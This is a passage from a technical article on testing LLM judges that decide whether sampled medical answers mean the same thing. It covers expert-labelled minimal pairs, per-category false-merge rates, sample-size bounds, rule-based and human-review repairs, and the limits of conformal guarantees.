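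Ordinary samples contain few pairs that differ only in a dose or a "not", so the tester has to add more. The simplest way is to copy a real answer and change one detail in it that the experts listed. The test also needs pairs that say the same thing in different words, because otherwise a judge that always answered "different" would pass.

A model can write these pairs, but people should check them. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested what happens when a model does the checking. They used English and Quebec French sentence pairs that 12 to 21 people had already judged. In each pair, one sentence was meant to be acceptable and the other unacceptable. Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged some pairs as faulty even though most people supported their labels. Ten small open models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those pairs than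 on the other pairs whose labels most people supported. Removing all the pairs Gemini flagged raised the open models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random did not change the scores.

These pairs test grammar rather than meaning, but a sameness test could go wrong in the same way. A model that fails to detect a changed condition might discard the pair as mislabelled, and the test would lose evidence of that failure.

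### Having two experts label the pairs

At least two experts should label every pair without seeing each other's labels or the judge's verdict. Their disagreement limits what the test can show. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people decided whether texts were equivalent in 150 examples and agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63. The judge's kappa was 0.68 with one and 0.64 with the other. Labels like these can't show whether a judge with a kappa of 0.70 is better than one with 0.65.

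The choice of expert can also change the result. *SECA* (2025) compared two human annotators' judgments with those of a model that checked whether reworded questions were equivalent. One annotator judged 77% of the pairs that the model accepted to be equivalent, and the other judged 68% to be.

Experts can settle their disagreements by discussion, but the tester should still report how often they disagreed beforehand. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts scored the agreement within each of 100 lists of five answers and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge's score matched their consensus exactly on 66% of the lists and came within one point on 91%. Whether 66% is poor depends on how often the two experts had matched each other before their discussion. If experts keep disagreeing about one kind of difference between answers, that kind probably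 needs a clearer rule.

### Counting false merges by kind

Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistakes. The model in *SECA* was 81% to 87% accurate, but all its errors were false merges, which are the worse kind for a safety check because they count different answers as agreeing.

A model can also have high overall accuracy but fail on rare cases. Tang and Qu had three models choose the better sentence in each of the English pairs, and the models agreed with the human majority 94% to 95% of the time. A panel of five people agreed with the majority of the other judges 93% of the time. But people rejected the labels of 19 of the 348 pairs, and the models caught only 9% to 20% of these, while a single person caught 47%. The percentages for the rejected labels are rough because there were so few.

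To expose such failures, the tester should report false merges separately for each difference on the list. Here is an invented result for the hospital, using only pairs that should stay apart:

| Difference | Pairs tested | Wrongly merged | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug name | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Dose or unit | 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Negation | 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Condition, such as healthy kidneys | 40 | 6 | 27% |

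The judge is right on 98.8% of these pairs overall, but it misses 15% of the changed conditions. The hospital could still use it for questions about drug names and send questions with conditions to a pharmacist.

### How many pairs are enough?

The last column of the table gives the upper limit at 95% confidence. If a judge makes no mistakes on n independent pairs, the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

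A judge that makes no mistakes on 300 pairs of differing answers could still wrongly merge up to about 1% of such pairs. At that error rate, it would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 300 pairs (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). To lower the limit to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 pairs without a mistake. Small audits therefore leave a lot of uncertainty. When people reject 2 of 15 acceptances, as they did with the GPT-5 judge, the true rate of wrong acceptances could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

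The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) notes that comparisons sharing a prompt are not. Suppose the 300 pairs come from only 30 questions, ten from each, and the judge's errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula that Kohli used for correlated judges, the 300 pairs then provide only as much information as about 55 independent pairs, and the limit rises from 1% to about 5%. It is better to take one pair from each of 300 questions.

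Each kind of difference needs its own 300 pairs. With eight kinds, two experts and a minute per pair, the labelling takes 80 hours.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the combination of answering model, judge and style of answer that was tested. A new answering model may confuse different drugs from the ones the old model confused, or word its answers differently. A new judge, or the old judge with a new prompt, may make different mistakes even if its accuracy is the same. Longer answers make false splits and missed differences more likely.

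Test results for a population may also not hold for part of it. Matta and colleagues point out that a confidence score can be well calibrated across a collection of questions but badly calibrated on one topic within it. A hospital that starts taking questions about children should therefore test the judge separately on those questions.

Testing a new judge takes less work than testing a new answering model. The experts' labels describe the pairs of answers, so they remain valid when the judge changes, and testers can run the new judge on the old pairs. A new answering model writes new answers, which the experts have to label. Testers who adjust a prompt until it passes on the saved pairs also need new pairs for the final test.

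### Repairing a judge that fails

If the judge merges too many answers, the operator can add other checks. They differ in which errors they prevent and in what they cost:

| Repair | Errors it can prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extract fields and compare them by rule | Changed doses, units, dates or sides | Designing the fields, and one model call per answer |
| Check negation separately | Opposite findings | Writing and maintaining rules |
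| Ask about contradictions as well | Conflicts that the first question missed | Up to 45 more calls for ten answers |
| Combine different kinds of judge | Errors that only one judge makes | More computation and more false splits |
| Have people review unanimous answers | False merges and consistent errors | Expert time |

A model reads each answer and fills in a form with the drug, dose, unit and frequency, and whether the answer recommends the drug or warns against it. Code then compares the forms field by field.

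The best evidence that models can fill in such forms comes from the hospital reports in Spaanderman and colleagues' study. The best model for each task scored between 0.70 and 0.95. On the five tasks for which the researchers had measured agreement between human annotators, its score was at most 0.03 below that agreement and sometimes higher. Models with 4 to 40 billion parameters averaged 0.77, about the same as much larger ones, so a hospital could run one on its own computers. Models with fewer than 4 billion averaged only 0.57.

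Once the fields are filled in, most comparisons may not need a model. In the bibliography study, exact or normalised matching settled 94% of the fields. However, extraction mistakes cause false splits between answers that agree. If the model fills in 5% of forms wrongly and the errors are independent, about 40% of sets of ten answers that all agree will contain at least one wrong form. The comparison also misses any difference that no field records.

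*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check AI-written discharge summaries against patients' records. Both texts are split into claims, each with an entity such as a drug, an attribute such as its dosage, a value and a time. An encoder finds the closest claim in the record, but rules decide whether the two agree. One rule checks both claims for negation cues such as "no", "denies" and "ruled out", and rejects the summary's claim if only one of them is negated. Five other rules cover numbers, timing, omissions, states that can't occur together, and treatments that a diagnosis implies.

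In a test on 3,786 claims from 104 summaries, 89% of the claims the system accepted were supported by the record, and it accepted 82% of all supported claims. It also accepted about 30% of the unsupported claims, so it couldn't serve as the only safeguard.

Removing the negation rule lowered precision from 0.89 to 0.80 and recall from 0.82 to 0.71. Removing the number rule lowered them further, to 0.75 and 0.66. The drop in precision makes sense, but the drop in recall is odd because a claim has to pass every rule, so removing one should let more supported claims through. Something else probably changed between the runs, so these figures are weak evidence of how much each rule contributes.

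Rules of this kind take little computation, but someone has to maintain them to handle phrases like "no change in the tumour", which contains a "no" but doesn't deny that there is a tumour. Zeba and colleagues also had two clinicians check the results, and they tested only 104 records because labelling every claim took so much time.

When a judge says that two answers mean the same, the operator can also ask it, "Could following one of them break the advice in the other?" If the judge answers "yes" to both questions, the operator can keep the answers apart or send them to a person. The evidence that this helps is indirect. When Tang and Qu had models rate each English sentence separately, the models caught 38% to 52% of the pairs that people rejected, compared with 9% to 20% when they chose between the two sentences. But people had rejected only 9% to 19% of the pairs the models flagged this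 way. A second question may likewise catch more differences but raise many false alarms.

**Combining different judges.** In Pearson and colleagues' radiology study, a method that compared extracted medical terms without a language model matched the radiologists' rating 55% of the time. A combined score that also used Llama 3.1 matched it 67% of the time. The researchers had adjusted the weights in the combined score partly to fit the radiologists' ratings, so it might do less well on new reports.

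An operator could use two judges and treat two answers as different whenever either judge marks them as different. If one judge misses 5% of differences and the other 10%, and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.5%. If each also wrongly separates 5% of matching pairs, together they wrongly separate nearly 10%. Pairing two language models would help less because they share many errors, so it is better to pair a prompted model with a set of rules or an encoder trained on wrong answers, like the one Hoche and colleagues used. Training such an encoder requires its own labelled answers.

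### Having people check unanimous answers

This is the only repair in the table that also finds consistent errors, because reviewers can compare the answers with an outside record. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes agreement with such a record as more independent evidence than agreement among one model's samples.

The operator draws a random sample of the unanimous answers. For each one, a reviewer checks whether the ten replies mean the same thing, and whether the shared answer is right according to a source such as a current guideline. The reviewer should record the two results separately, because a better judge would prevent only the false merges, where replies with different meanings were counted as the same.

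In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, a judge that merged 5% of the scattered errors released 806 answers, including 80 consistent errors and 6 false merges. A random sample of 200 released answers would contain about 20 consistent errors and one or two false merges. Reviewing the sample at ten minutes per answer would take about 33 hours. If the reviewers find 21 errors, the true error rate among released answers is probably between 7% and 16%, which is enough to show that the system doesn't meet a 5% limit.

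The sample has to be random, because reviewers who check only the answers that users complain about will miss plausible errors that nobody noticed. The review doesn't correct errors in the 606 answers outside the sample, so the operator still has to decide whether to keep releasing answers automatically.

### What a statistical guarantee promises

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use questions with known answers to set a threshold, with a mathematical guarantee about new questions. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied it to agreement among samples from Gemini Pro. Their system scores an answer by how many of the other samples match it and declines to answer if the score is too low. To set the threshold, they choose the loosest one for which

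(W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration questions, W is how many of them the system would answer wrongly, and α is the chosen limit. With 200 questions and a limit of 5%, W can be at most 9. On average over possible calibration sets, the system will then answer no more than 5% of new questions wrongly. This requires the calibration and new questions to be exchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together before dividing them.

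The 5% limit is on wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only 20% of questions, up to a quarter of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The limit is also an average, and *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) warns that it may not hold for difficult questions.

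Consistent errors don't break the guarantee, but they can make it useless. In the example with 1,000 answers, the 80 consistent errors are 8% of all questions, and they pass even if the system requires unanimity, so the system can meet a 5% limit only by answering nothing.

Other conformal methods return a set of answers that contains a right one with a chosen probability. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) points out a similar limit on these methods. If the model's samples include no right answer for 10% of questions, sets chosen from those samples cannot contain a right answer 95% of the time.

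All these guarantees depend on how the calibration labels define a right answer. Kaur and colleagues labelled Mistral 7B's answers to one set of questions using three methods. GPT-4 marked 73% of the answers right, word overlap 45%, and an entailment model 11%. A threshold based on one set of labels therefore guarantees little under another. If a labeller never rejects right answers but accepts 40% of wrong ones, perhaps because it misses changed doses, a guaranteed error rate of 5% allows a true error rate of 8.3%.

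Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to correct for an imperfect labeller by using a smaller set of human labels. If the labeller flags a share TPR of wrong answers and FPR of right ones, a true error rate of α appears as

FPR + (TPR − FPR)α

Suppose the hospital wants to show that fewer than 10% of its unanimous answers are wrong, and a model marks 10,000 of them as right or wrong. People also mark 200, of which 20 are wrong, and the model flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. At those rates, if 10% of all the answers were wrong, the model would flag 13.5% of them. To allow for uncertainty in the 90% and 5% figures, the method requires the model to flag fewer than 10.8%. Nearly all of the gap between 13.5% and 10.8% is due to the small number of human labels, so marking another 10,000 answers with the model would hardly reduce it.

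The guarantee also lapses when the answers come from a different model than the one used for calibration. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a conformal filter on claims written by Qwen3-4B after calibrating it on claims from GPT-4. The share of true claims could fall below the promised level, especially when that level was high. Recalibrating takes little work if a program can check the new model's answers against a fixed key. With free text, the hospital has to pay experts to label the new answers or trust a model to decide whether each one matches the key.
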